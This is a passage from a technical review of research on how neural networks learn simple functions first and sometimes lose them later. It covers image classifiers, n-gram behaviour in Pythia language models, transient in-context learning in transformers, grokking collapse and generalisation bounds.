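A network late in training might fail on the artificial images only because they look so unlike photographs. Belrose and colleagues reduced this problem by editing real photographs. They changed the low-order statistics of images from one class to match those of another class, while altering each image as little as possible.

Their first-order edit adjusts the values of each pixel to follow the distribution of the same pixel in the target class. When they gave a photograph of a Pekinese dog the pixel statistics of goldfish, the grass became slightly darker and the fur reddish, but the picture still clearly showed a dog. The second-order edit changes the covariance as well, using

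T(x) = A(x − m₁) + m₂

where m₁ and m₂ are the means of the original and target classes, and A is the matrix that converts one covariance into the other with the smallest average change to the images.

Belrose and colleagues then scored the networks on how often they chose the target class, such as "goldfish" for the edited dog. A network that recognised the original object would score far below 10%. On CIFAR-10, every model they tested scored well above 10% for part of training. With second-order edits, ConvNeXt networks peaked at over 40% after 1,024 steps, less than three passes through the training set. With the pixel-by-pixel edits, the effect lasted from roughly step 16 to step 4,096 and was strongest at about step 512.

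Networks later stopped choosing the target class for most edited images. Losing the early behaviour is an improvement here, since the edited picture still shows a dog. Both the artificial and the edited images show that the network no longer relies on low-order statistics as it did at first. This change lowers its score on the artificial images but makes its answers on the edited ones more sensible.

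### Taking the simple clues out of the training data

If later learning depends on early learning, removing the low-order differences between classes from the training data should make learning harder. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) removed such differences from CIFAR-10, CIFARNet and SVHN. They first edited the images so that all classes had the same mean. To measure how hard learning was, they trained networks on increasing amounts of data and added up the loss on held-out images.

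Equalising the class means made learning harder and raised the final loss for every model and task. This could be because the late networks still used the class means, or because equalising them removed useful information that the network could have learned at any time. The result therefore isn't firm evidence that later learning builds on the early function.

Equalising the covariances as well gave mixed results. ConvNeXt and Swin networks learned very slowly at first, then improved sharply after about 16 epochs and finished with a lower loss than networks trained on the original images. Quirke and Belrose call this "backfiring". Their method edits each class differently, and the edits can leave traces in the higher-order statistics that reveal the class. Networks that missed the usual early stage could therefore still learn to use these traces.

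*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) later reported the same basic order of learning in diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. The networks began to use higher-order correlations only after about 1,000 steps. This is evidence about what networks learn first, but not about whether they later forget it.

There is still some doubt about what the bias favours. *Position* distinguishes it from the tendency to learn slowly varying functions first, which concerns the shape of the learned function rather than the statistics of its inputs. *Position* also suggests that networks may simply favour common patterns. That would change the explanation of the results above, but not the finding that networks stop classifying certain inputs correctly.

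### From single words to pairs to context

Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The simplest useful predictor is a unigram model, which ignores the preceding text and gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. A bigram model uses only the current token, so after "United" it gives "States" a high probability whatever came before. Longer n-gram models use more of the preceding text.

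These frequencies correspond to the statistics of images. If the only words are "apple" and "pear", we can write "apple" as (1, 0) and "pear" as (0, 1), so the text "apple apple pear" becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The average of one of these numbers over many texts is the frequency of a word at that position. The average product of two numbers from different positions is the frequency with which two words occur together at those positions. Belrose and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of words. They also proved that if two sources of text have the same n-gram frequencies, their statistics still match after a network turns the tokens into vectors.

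Belrose and colleagues tested the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and have public copies saved throughout training. They counted single tokens (unigrams) and pairs of adjacent tokens (bigrams) in the training text, generated artificial text from each set of counts, and measured each copy's loss on it. The lowest possible average loss was 2.89 bits per byte on the unigram text and 2.04 on the bigram text.

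The loss on both kinds of text fell steeply to a low between steps 64 and 256, earlier for unigram text than for bigram text. It then rose until about step 1,024, though by less than it had fallen. So the models first approached the simple predictors and then moved away from them, as the image networks had. Changing the random seed barely affected the curves.

Unlike the image networks, the language models then improved again. Belrose and colleagues attribute this recovery to in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier parts of a text to predict later parts. In the early copies of the largest model, loss was about the same at every position in the artificial text. In later copies, loss fell as the model read more, which suggests that it was picking up the text's peculiar frequencies. The late models could therefore predict the artificial text well without having regained their early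 function.

In smaller models, the loss on artificial text began rising again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that larger models have enough capacity to keep their early n-gram features, while smaller ones overwrite them. But better in-context learning in large models would produce a similar difference, so we can't tell from the loss curves which explanation is right.

### Bigram predictors inside trained models

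The loss curves don't show what happens to the weights that made the early predictions. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for those predictions inside Pythia models and several versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. They searched for a small set of weights that would behave like a bigram model with all the other weights set to zero.

The search leaves the weights themselves unchanged and learns a mask M, which assigns each weight a number between 0 and 1. As the search proceeds, these numbers move towards 0 (remove) or 1 (keep). The mask minimises

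difference from bigram predictions + λ × (share of weights kept)

where the difference is a cross-entropy loss and a larger λ favours a smaller subnetwork. Chang and Bergen always kept the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions, along with some weights that control the scale of the network's activity.

To compare a subnetwork with a bigram model, they measured the surprisal of every token in real web text under each model (the negative log of the probability the model gave that token), and calculated the correlation between the two sets of values. A correlation of 1 would mean that surprisal under one model increased linearly with surprisal under the other.

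| Model | Correlation of whole model with bigrams | Correlation of small subnetwork with bigrams | Weights in subnetwork | Share of searchable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.953 | 7.2 million | 8.5% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.959 | 1.4 million | 0.17% |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.952 | 0.9 million | 1.1% |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.946 | 0.7 million | 0.10% |

Each trained model contains a small subnetwork that is close to a bigram predictor, although the full model is far from one. Subnetworks with more weights matched a bigram predictor better, up to roughly 10 million weights, regardless of the full model's size.

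Removing the bigram subnetwork from the trained model greatly increased its loss and reduced its output to repetitions of a single common token. Removing a random set of weights with the same size and distribution across layers had almost no effect. Chang and Bergen also searched for the small set of weights that best reproduced the full model's own predictions. In Pythia 1B, this set contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork, over 15 times the overlap expected by chance, and removing it did about as much damage as removing the bigram subnetwork. So the weights that can make bigram predictions are also among the most important to the full model.

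### What the search can and cannot find

A search over hundreds of millions of weights might assemble a bigram predictor that the model doesn't use. Chang and Bergen tested this by randomizing all of Pythia 1B's weights except its trained embeddings. With no penalty on size, the search found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.986, compared with 0.987 in the fully trained model. When the embeddings were random too, the correlation was 0.896.

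Finding a bigram subnetwork in a trained model doesn't show that its layers have retained one from early training, because the search can build one from random layers and trained embeddings. Most of the relevant information may be in the embeddings, but they aren't sufficient by themselves. Removing every searchable weight from Pythia 1B reduced the correlation to 0.628.

The comparison with random weights also doesn't show how small such a subnetwork can be. Without a size penalty, most searches kept about half the weights, while the subnetwork in the trained Pythia 1B used 0.17% of the model's weights. The removal experiment is better evidence than the search, since the loss rises only if the model depends on the removed weights. But the model might depend on them for something other than bigram predictions. The first layer turns representations of the current token into ones closer to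 the next token, and later layers may need this whatever they compute. Chang and Bergen therefore don't claim that a full model makes bigram predictions as an intermediate step.

They also repeated the search on saved copies from throughout training. In Pythia 1B, subnetworks matched the bigram model best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model had come closest to it. After that, a good match required more weights. A subnetwork of 500,000 weights could reach an estimated correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at step 143,000. Subnetworks also spread beyond the first layer, where most of their weights had been.

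Chang and Bergen suggest that later training partly reuses these weights for more refined predictions. This would be partial loss in the internal sense, with the bigram information still present but harder to isolate. Because each search started afresh, the results show that a good subnetwork existed at every stage but don't establish that it consisted of the same weights each time.

### How a network can both keep and lose a simple function

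Two of these studies tested Pythia models and found changes in opposite directions. In one, the full models became worse at predicting bigram text between roughly steps 256 and 1,024. In the other, the subnetwork of Pythia 1B that best computed bigrams kept improving until about step 4,000.

A model could do this by adding corrections to a simple prediction. Suppose its first layer favours "States" after "United", and later layers reduce this preference when the word before "United" is "Manchester". On ordinary text, the model keeps the bigram rule's correct answers and fixes some of its mistakes. On artificial text, where "Manchester United States" may be normal, the model predicts worse than before it learned the correction. Removing the later layers' contribution restores the bigram prediction.

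The image results are also compatible with the 2019 plateau in performance correlation. In the two-pixel example, the early rule accounts for 0.277 bits of the later rule's success on real images, about 94% of the maximum possible. The figure would be 52% if the two rules made independent errors. By the 2019 measure, the later rule has retained nearly everything the early rule contributed, even though its accuracy on independent-pixel images has fallen by twelve points. It also misclassifies about 4% of real images that the early rule got right, but this loss is smaller than the 10% it gains.

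In this example, unlike in the language models, no separate component preserves the early rule, because that rule added the second pixel and the later one subtracts it. Accuracy on simplified inputs therefore can't show whether a network has built on its early function or replaced it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, treats the order of learning as established for both images and text. Whether the early components survive is much less certain, because only the language studies have looked for them, and their search method can find a bigram predictor even in random weights.

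## Networks that drop a general solution for a specialised one

When the Pythia language models got worse at bigram text, they were losing only a crude approximation. Some small networks first learn a solution that works well on their training data and on related tasks they have never seen, but with more training on the same kind of data, they replace it with one that works only on the tasks they trained on.

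The clearest examples involve in-context learning of whole tasks. For instance, a language model given "hot → cold, wet → dry, tall →" may answer "short" without any change to its weights.

### Ridge regression that comes and goes

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to do linear regression in context. Each training sequence has a hidden task t, a list of eight numbers. The sequence shows a series of inputs x, each followed by an output y = t·x plus noise, and the transformer has to predict each y from the pairs before it. The inputs and noise are new in every sequence, but the task comes from a fixed list of M tasks, drawn from a Gaussian distribution before training.

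There are two good ways to solve this problem. Ridge regression assumes that the task could be any draw from the Gaussian, and estimates it as

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

where X holds the inputs so far, Y holds their outputs, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The specialised predictor assumes that the task is one of the M on the list. It averages the listed tasks, giving task m a weight proportional to

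exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − tₘ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

so tasks that fit the pairs so far count for more. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes both methods as Bayesian averaging with different starting beliefs, one spread over all possible tasks and the other confined to the list.

Suppose each task is a single number, the list contains only +1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.125, and the first pair is x = 1, y = 0.5. Ridge regression estimates the task as 0.44, while the specialised predictor estimates it as 0.999. If the task is on the list, it is almost certainly +1, and the specialised predictor is much closer. If the task is a new one with a true value of 0.5, ridge regression is closer. Further examples will bring it closer to 0.5, while the specialised predictor will stay near 1 however many examples it is given.

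For any finite list, the specialised predictor has the lowest possible expected loss on the training tasks, although its advantage shrinks as the list grows. A network can therefore lower its expected training loss by switching from ridge regression to the specialised predictor. The specialised predictor also does better on new sequences whose tasks come from the list, so its advantage does not come from fitting noise.

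### Measuring the switch

Panwar and colleagues called the change "forgetting". Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied it in more detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* and called it "transient ridge". They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps without weight decay. Each network saw about 154 million sequences, all new. Throughout training, they measured the loss on 512 sequences whose tasks came from the whole Gaussian distribution instead of from the list.

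| Tasks on the list | Step with lowest loss on new tasks | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 to 40 | Straight to the specialised predictor |
| 6 to 8 | 1,360 to 1,860 | Partly towards ridge, then specialised |
| 16 to 128 | 2,570 to 14,700 | Towards ridge, then specialised |
| 182 to 256 | 24,900 to 29,700 | Towards ridge, then partly back |
| 362 or more | 28,300 or later | To ridge, with no departure by the end |

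The researchers also tested whether the networks changed how they handled familiar tasks. One task appeared on every list, so they recorded every network's predictions on 512 sequences from that task at about 2,200 points in training. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of measurements varies most. The second-strongest direction corresponded to the difference between the two predictors. Networks with intermediate lists moved towards ridge regression along this direction before turning towards the specialised predictor.

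This kind of analysis can produce turns even from a random walk. Carroll and colleagues treated these turns as meaningful only because they coincided with the turning points in the loss on new tasks. The first two directions captured only 27.5% of the variation, so the networks were also changing in many other ways.

Panwar and colleagues had used larger, eight-layer transformers and lists of up to about a million tasks. With 128 to 2,048 tasks, a network at its best matched ridge regression on new tasks and did as well on them as on its training tasks, but by the end of training its predictions fell between those of ridge regression and the specialised predictor. With 16 to 64 tasks, networks never did as well on new tasks as on familiar ones, and ended up matching the specialised predictor. The paper's main text labels this group "no forgetting", but its appendix describes the forgetting.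 With 4,096 tasks or more, networks kept ridge regression.

The effect persisted across learning rates and model sizes and was stronger when each task had more numbers. With 256 to 2,048 tasks, larger networks forgot more, which suggests that limited capacity is not the only reason networks overwrite early solutions.

This is clear behavioural forgetting, since the late networks do worse than the early ones on the same new tasks. They forgot nothing in the predictive sense, because they kept doing well on their training tasks. Neither study checked whether any components of the late networks still computed ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues caution that their transformers may not follow either ideal predictor on every input.

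### A trade between loss and complexity

Panwar and colleagues speculate that networks learn ridge regression first because a smooth Gaussian distribution is simpler than a long list of arbitrary tasks. That would explain why networks learn it first, but not why they later abandon it. Carroll and colleagues propose that training balances loss against complexity, and that the balance shifts over time.

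They take the idea from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all possible settings of a network's weights and updates it as examples arrive. After n examples, one can compare two solutions by giving each a score of approximately

nL + k log n

where L is the solution's average loss per example and k is its complexity. The solution with the lower score has more of the learner's belief.

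The first term grows because each additional example adds to the penalty for a higher loss. The second term depends on how precisely the weights have to be set. If the loss rises in every direction around a solution, n examples narrow each weight to a range of about 1/√n. With d weights, the volume of good settings shrinks like n^(−d/2), so k is d/2. If the loss stays flat in some directions, k is smaller. Carroll and colleagues call k the local learning coefficient, and it roughly measures how many weights matter.

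For example, a simple solution might have a loss of 0.10 and a complexity of 10, while a complex one might have a loss of 0.09 and a complexity of 60.

| Examples n | Score of simple solution | Score of complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 169 | 504 |
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 1,453 |
| 54,500 | 5,559 | 5,559 |
| 200,000 | 20,122 | 18,732 |

The complex solution is favoured once 0.01n exceeds 50 log n, which happens at about n = 54,500 with natural logarithms. If its loss were lower by only 0.005, the switch would come at about n = 116,700.

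This could account for the effect of the number of tasks. With a single task, the specialised predictor is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs and can ignore the examples in the context. It is simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so the network should learn it directly. With an intermediate number of tasks, the specialised predictor is more accurate but also more complex, so the network should learn ridge regression first and then switch. As the number of tasks grows further, the difference in loss shrinks and the switch should come later, so training may end before it happens.

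To test this, Carroll and colleagues estimated k for fully trained networks by letting the weights vary randomly around their final values and measuring how much the loss rose. For networks that ended up specialised, k increased with the number of tasks on the list and overtook the value for ridge regression at about the length where transience began. By this measure, the solution that networks lost on lists of intermediate length was the simpler one.

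Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. The estimates stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues found surprising. They suggest that the networks may have learned the specialised predictor only approximately. If the explanation is right, k should also rise within a single run when the network moves away from ridge regression. It did for some of the shorter intermediate lists, but for longer ones the rise was weak or absent. Complexity was falling in all the networks at around that stage, which could have hidden a rise.

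### Why sample size is not training time

The formula describes how a Bayesian learner changes as it receives more examples. Applying it to a network trained by SGD is only an analogy, in which the number of training steps takes the place of n.

A Bayesian learner considers every setting of the weights at once, so its belief can shift to a distant solution as soon as that solution scores better. SGD has only one setting at a time and must reach the new solution through small steps. How quickly it gets there depends on the learning rate and the batch size, neither of which appears in the formula. Repeated passes through a fixed dataset add steps without increasing n. In the regression experiments, every sequence was new, so n and the number of steps grew together, but no known rule converts one into the other.

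The two processes also seem to differ in how abruptly they happen. In the illustration above, the odds would move from about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to 22,000 to 1 against it over about 2,200 examples, whereas Panwar and colleagues' transformers drifted away from ridge regression gradually.

The most serious mismatch between the formula and the results is for long task lists. The formula predicts that the specialised predictor eventually wins for any finite list, but networks trained on 362 or more tasks showed no sign of moving away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations. The networks may be too small to store that many tasks, and smaller architectures did have slightly lower thresholds. Training may have been too short, although near the threshold, loss on new tasks reached its lowest point well before training ended. Networks may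 also become less able to change late in training, or SGD may follow different rules. The researchers reach no firm conclusion and claim only that SGD qualitatively resembles Bayesian selection in this setting.

### In-context learning that gives way to memory

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found a similar change in image classification. They trained 12-layer transformers on handwritten characters from 1,600 classes. Each input contained eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled ninth. Three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth, and every class kept the same label throughout training. A network could therefore answer by copying the label of a matching image or by remembering which label went with which character.

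They told these strategies apart with inputs on which only one of them works. To test copying, they relabelled two classes 0 and 1 at random for each sequence, so remembered labels were useless. To test memory, they removed every image of the ninth image's class from the context.

Accuracy on the copying test rose and then declined over runs of up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the memory test rose slowly, and the training loss kept falling. An earlier study had stopped the same experiment after 500,000 steps, before copying accuracy peaked, so it could not have shown the decline.

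The training sequences almost never repeated, but they drew on the same 32,000 images. Over a full-length run, the network had to classify each image about 50,000 times, which gave it plenty of opportunity to memorise the label. It is puzzling that the network stopped copying, since copying could also solve every training example. Singh, Chan and colleagues suggest that a transformer can never match images perfectly, because its attention always spreads a little weight over the wrong positions. Remembering the label would then allow a slightly lower loss. They did not test this idea in the 2023 paper.

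Making the networks deeper did not prevent the decline. More classes, wider networks and a moderately uneven mix of common and rare classes delayed or slowed it. The decline also appeared when the researchers replaced the images with word vectors from the LLaMA language models, but they did not train any full language models.

### What regularisation changes

Singh, Chan and colleagues then added a penalty on large weights. Stronger penalties slowed the decline in copying, until copying no longer declined during the runs. Use of memory instead rose at first and then faded. When the penalty's strength exceeded 0.0001, however, copying became transient again and accuracy on the memory test stayed at zero. A penalty that strong probably prevented the network from learning the task well.

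Penalising only the weights in the attention layers, which move information between positions, did not stop the decline, but penalising those in either the image encoder or the fully connected layers reduced it. Earlier research had found that transformers store much of their memorised information in the fully connected layers, so penalising those layers probably discouraged memorising without directly weakening copying.

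Singh, Chan and colleagues infer that copying requires smaller weights than memorising. If smaller weights make a solution simpler, the networks lost the simpler one. The result also shows that weight decay does not always erase what a network learned early. In the ResNet experiments on initial weight scale, weight decay removed traces of the starting point that the data did not support. Here the data supported both strategies, and weight decay favoured copying, which needed smaller weights.

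### Rival strategies with shared parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined the workings of a smaller transformer with two attention layers. The network was given two labelled characters, then a third to classify. They found that its late strategy matched the third character to its memorised label, found that label in the context and copied it, even if it was next to the wrong image. This strategy was not pure memory, because the network was barely better than chance when the correct label was missing from the context.

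Swapping the two labels in the context showed which strategy the network was using. Early in training, the network gave the swapped label, as expected if it was copying from the context. Late in training, it gave the label it had learned during training. The two strategies coexisted between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the network gradually shifted from the first to the second.

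In both strategies, the second layer found a label and copied it to the output. Early on, the first layer attached information about each image to the label that followed it, so the second layer could find the label of the matching image. Later, the first layer stopped doing this, and the second layer instead found the label that the network had learned to associate with the third character.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues checked this by combining the first layer from each stage of training with the second layer from the end. After the initial phase of learning, each combined network behaved almost exactly like the original network at the same stage. Freezing the first layer also stopped the behaviour from changing further. This is good evidence of partial loss in the internal sense, with the first layer losing its part in the early solution while the second layer kept its function.

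The shared layer also helped the early strategy develop. On data that only copying could solve, a network trained from scratch learned very slowly. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a fully trained network, even though the fully trained network no longer relied on copying. The researchers also tried second layers from a network trained only on data where copying was useless, and these helped if they came from a middle stage of training. The early strategy therefore seems to have depended partly on components that were already forming for the later one.

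To explain why copying appears and then fades, they propose a small mathematical model. Copying consists of three parts, a, b and c, and remembering consists of d, b and c. If E₁ and E₂ are the errors of the two strategies, the loss is

(E₁ + μ) E₂ + α‖a ⊗ d‖²

The last term penalises having both a and d, so the strategies compete, while b and c help both. If μ is above zero, even perfect copying leaves some loss unless E₂ is also zero, so the model eventually relies on remembering. But d is larger than a and takes longer to learn. In simulations, the model almost learns a, then loses it as d develops.

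If μ is zero, neither strategy has a lasting advantage and the one learned faster should persist. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tested this by making copying easier. In the original task, the matching image was usually a different drawing of the same character. When they used the identical drawing instead, copying persisted to the end of training. With the same change, copying also persisted in the larger 12-layer design, at least for the length of the run. This is strong evidence that networks lose the early strategy because it is slightly worse on the training data, rather than because continued training erases whatever came first.

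Whether the lost strategy was simpler depends on how simplicity is measured. Copying seems to need smaller weights, and it doesn't require the network to store labels for 12,800 characters. But a single attention layer can learn the remembering strategy, while copying normally takes two layers. The experiments do establish that copying was faster to learn.

### A late collapse after grokking

The networks in these experiments remained accurate on new inputs of the kind they trained on. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, report a case in which a network lost even that accuracy long after grokking, the delayed generalisation that can follow memorisation.

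Researchers trained a three-layer fully connected network with layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST digits for about 10 million steps. Training accuracy levelled off between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. Test accuracy began to rise quickly only after that, and peaked at about a million steps. It then fell to about 50%, although the network still classified every training digit correctly. The researchers call this late drop anti-grokking. It is forgetting in the predictive sense, and neither new data nor added label noise caused it.

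The collapse happened without weight decay. In a comparison run with weight decay, test accuracy fell slightly from its peak and then levelled off. This fits the copying experiments, where a moderate penalty on the weights also protected the more general solution. But the general solution here came after the network had fitted its training set, so the collapse is not evidence that networks forget the functions they learn first.

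Prakash and Martin looked for the cause of the collapse in the weights. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement but keeps their values. A few shuffled matrices still had eigenvalues far larger than random-matrix theory predicts, and these outliers became more common as test accuracy fell. Outliers that survive shuffling must come from the values of the weights, such as a few extremely large ones. Their timing makes them a useful warning sign but doesn't show that they caused the collapse.

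Prakash and Martin's longer follow-up, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), reports the same collapse in a transformer trained on modular addition. It also traces some of the outliers in the digit network to individual training examples that the network had memorised. The abstract describes test accuracy as falling "back to chance" in both networks, but chance on ten digits is about 10%. The digit network's accuracy fell to about 50%, so it had lost much, but not all, of its ability to generalise.

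The follow-up is by the same two researchers, so it is not an independent replication. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) discusses the collapse and predicts how changes in weight decay should affect it, but its own experiments run for at most 50,000 steps. In the digit experiment, test accuracy had not begun its main rise by that point.

It is unclear whether the network lost a simpler solution. Its weights grew throughout training, so the general solution had smaller weights than the one that replaced it, but larger weights than the earlier one that only memorised the digits. Small weights therefore do not distinguish the general solution from the other two. Another measure, meant to approximate the complexity of the network's internal circuits, stayed low during the collapse. The modular-addition transformer might be a better test case, because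 the general solution to that task can leave a recognisable periodic pattern in the weights. If the pattern were still there after the collapse, the network would have stopped using the general solution without losing it.

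## What survival of the simple function would mean for generalisation

The digit network that collapsed late in training lost much of its test accuracy along with its general solution. Conversely, Nakkiran and colleagues argue that networks generalise partly because SGD finds a simple function that generalises and then keeps it. How much this explains depends on how accurate the simple function is and whether it stays accurate on the inputs the network receives later.

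### A floor under test accuracy

Let L be the simple classifier and F the finished network. The network gets right every point that L gets right, except for those it has lost, so

accuracy(F) ≥ accuracy(L) − P(L right and F wrong)

If the last term is zero, the network is at least as accurate as L. If L is 75% accurate and the network is wrong on a tenth of the examples L gets right, the network's accuracy is at least 67.5%.

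The floor explains generalisation only if there is some independent reason to expect L itself to generalise. Simple classes provide one, because a learner with few functions to choose from is unlikely to find one that fits the training set by luck. For a class of K functions and n training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, no function's test error exceeds its training error by more than

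√((ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For a linear classifier of MNIST digits with 785 weights, each stored in 8 bits, the formula allows a gap of 19 percentage points with 60,000 training images and δ = 0.05. A classifier that gets 87% of its training images right is therefore very likely to get at least 68% of new ones right. The convolutional network that Nakkiran and colleagues trained on this task has at least 4 million weights in its two large layers alone. For that network, the formula allows a gap of over 1,000 points, so it guarantees nothing about accuracy on new images.

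This method doesn't always give a useful guarantee, even for linear classifiers. For CIFAR-10 photographs, with 3,073 weights and 50,000 images, the gap is 41 points, which is too large to be useful for a classifier that is only 58% accurate. Sharper bounds exist, and a held-out test set can establish the accuracy of any fixed classifier to within a point or two. But a test set can also establish the network's accuracy directly, and that wouldn't explain why the network generalises.

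High accuracy by itself keeps measured forgetting low, so retention can explain accuracy only if there is a reason, independent of the test results, to expect retention. The linear model with name tags provides such a reason, but there is no comparable derivation for the image networks.

### How much the linear classifier covers

A network that fully retains the best linear classifier is guaranteed only about 58% accuracy at telling the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, while Nakkiran and colleagues' ResNet exceeds 90%. The table compares each of their simple functions with a network that is exactly 90% accurate, whose predictions carry 0.531 bits of information about the label. The accuracies of the three small convolutional networks are estimated from their null-model ratios.

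| Simple function | Accuracy | Information about the label | Share of the network's bits | Share of the network's accuracy above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 58% | 0.019 bits | 3.5% | 20% |
| Two-layer network | about 73% | 0.16 bits | 30% | 58% |
| Four-layer network | about 78% | 0.24 bits | 45% | 70% |
| Six-layer network | about 82% | 0.32 bits | 60% | 80% |

The linear classifier accounts for little of the network's success by either measure. Its share would be larger on easier tasks. On digits, for example, a linear classifier with 87% accuracy has about 48% of the information that a network with 99% accuracy would have. Nakkiran and colleagues claim only that linear retention explains part of generalisation, and say that a full explanation would also have to include more complex functions.

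That is the purpose of their ladder conjecture, in which the network learns and keeps a series of increasingly complex functions. But if the network keeps every correct answer of the most accurate function in the series, the simpler ones don't raise the guaranteed minimum accuracy. The guarantee then depends on why the most accurate function generalises. The counting argument can't explain that when the function is a six-layer convolutional network, which also has far too many possible settings. A function that accounts for most of the network's accuracy is nearly as hard to explain as the network itself, and the functions that are easy to guarantee account for little of it.

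Nakkiran and colleagues found separate plateaus for the three shallow networks, which gives the conjectured ladder some support. The lower steps might also matter because they help training reach the higher ones. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) uses functions with this property. The inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, and a "staircase" function adds up x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on. Each term builds on the one before, and networks learn the terms in order. The time needed to learn a staircase grows only polynomially with its length, while for a parity function, which has only the final product, it grows exponentially. The early terms therefore make the later ones much easier to find, but this doesn't explain why the trained network should do well on new data.

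### What "more complex" might mean

Nakkiran and colleagues ask for a measure of complexity that increases during training and also implies generalisation. No later work seems to have produced a generally accepted one. Das and colleagues list several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent, including low frequency, few linear regions and a small average slope.

Qiu and colleagues measure a feature's complexity by how long gradient-based training takes to learn it. This is precise, but it makes "networks learn simple features first" nearly true by definition, and a function that is quick to learn needn't generalise. A function can also be slow to learn without belonging to a large class. An input with 20 entries has only about a million possible parity functions, so with 20,000 examples the counting formula allows a gap of just two points, whether the function is a product of four entries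 or of ten. Yet networks take much longer to learn the product of ten, and when the data also contained a simpler misleading pattern, many of Qiu and colleagues' runs on 20,000 examples never learned the product well.

Other researchers look for steps in the training process itself. When a network starts from very small weights, gradient descent can move between saddle points, where the loss is almost flat, and the network seems to become more complex with each move. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) cites Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), who argue that this explains simplicity bias across network architectures. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have proved that such steps occur in linear networks and in two-layer networks on particular training data, but proving this for the whole of training in deeper networks remains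 an open problem.

The steps also depend on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares how linear networks learn under ordinary gradient descent and under spectral gradient descent, an idealised version of a newer optimiser called Muon. Ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first, while spectral gradient descent avoids the saddle points and learns the patterns at more even rates. A ladder defined by the order of learning is therefore partly a property of the training method, and it can't explain how networks that learn without such a ladder generalise.

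*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach closer to the counting argument. It adds the number of bits needed to describe a function to the number needed to describe the labels once the function is known. The best function is the one with the smallest total. In an invented example, one feature takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per label, while another takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The first gives the smaller total up to 2,250 examples, and the second does after that.

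On a partly artificial benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks chose features in the same order as an ideal compressor. But this order concerns increasing training set size, not time within a single training run. The theory also allows a learner to drop the first feature after moving to the second, so it formalises the progression from simpler to more complex features but doesn't support the claim that the simpler ones survive.

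### When the simple function is misleading

The floor holds for whatever kind of data L's accuracy is measured on. If L relies on a pattern that later disappears, its accuracy and the floor both fall, and keeping L's answers can then do harm.

Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, contains photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and in 95% of the 4,795 training images the background matches the bird. The bird is the core feature, and the background is a spurious feature, or misleading cue. Researchers usually report accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, because failures on the rare ones barely lower the average. A classifier that used only the background would be 95% accurate on images like those in the training set and always wrong on waterbirds over land.

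A training procedure cannot easily distinguish Waterbirds from the linear model with name tags. In the linear model, the signal agreed with 90% of the labels, and memorising the exceptions was harmless because they were errors. In Waterbirds, the background agrees with 95% of the labels, but the exceptions are labelled correctly. If the simple function survives and the network memorises these exceptions one by one, it can fit its whole training set and still rely on the background for new images, even when the background is misleading.

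Qiu and colleagues studied how long such cues last. In one of their tasks, the label was the product of ten input entries (the core feature), and the cue was the product of four others, which agreed with the label with probability λ. When λ was 0.9, small two-layer networks trained on a constant supply of new examples learned the cue first and the core feature later. Even at λ = 0.99, they eventually fitted the core feature perfectly.

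But they didn't forget the cue. To check whether the hidden layer still encoded it, Qiu and colleagues fitted a new final layer to predict the cue instead of the label. At high values of λ, the cue remained easy to recover after long training, even with a penalty on large weights. At about λ = 0.6, it faded as the network learned the core feature. This dependence on λ suggests that the cue persists because the data continue to support it, not only because of where the network started.

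### Why the cue stays

Qiu and colleagues explain this by treating the output as the sum of a core score of size γ_c and a cue score of size γ_s. The two scores have the same sign when the features agree and opposite signs otherwise. The average loss is

−λ ln φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − λ) ln φ(γ_c − γ_s)

where φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a score into a probability. Before the network learns the core feature, γ_c is zero and the best cue score is ln(λ/(1 − λ)). At that point, Qiu and colleagues calculate, the push on the weights towards the core feature is only 4λ(1 − λ) times as strong as it would be without the correlation.

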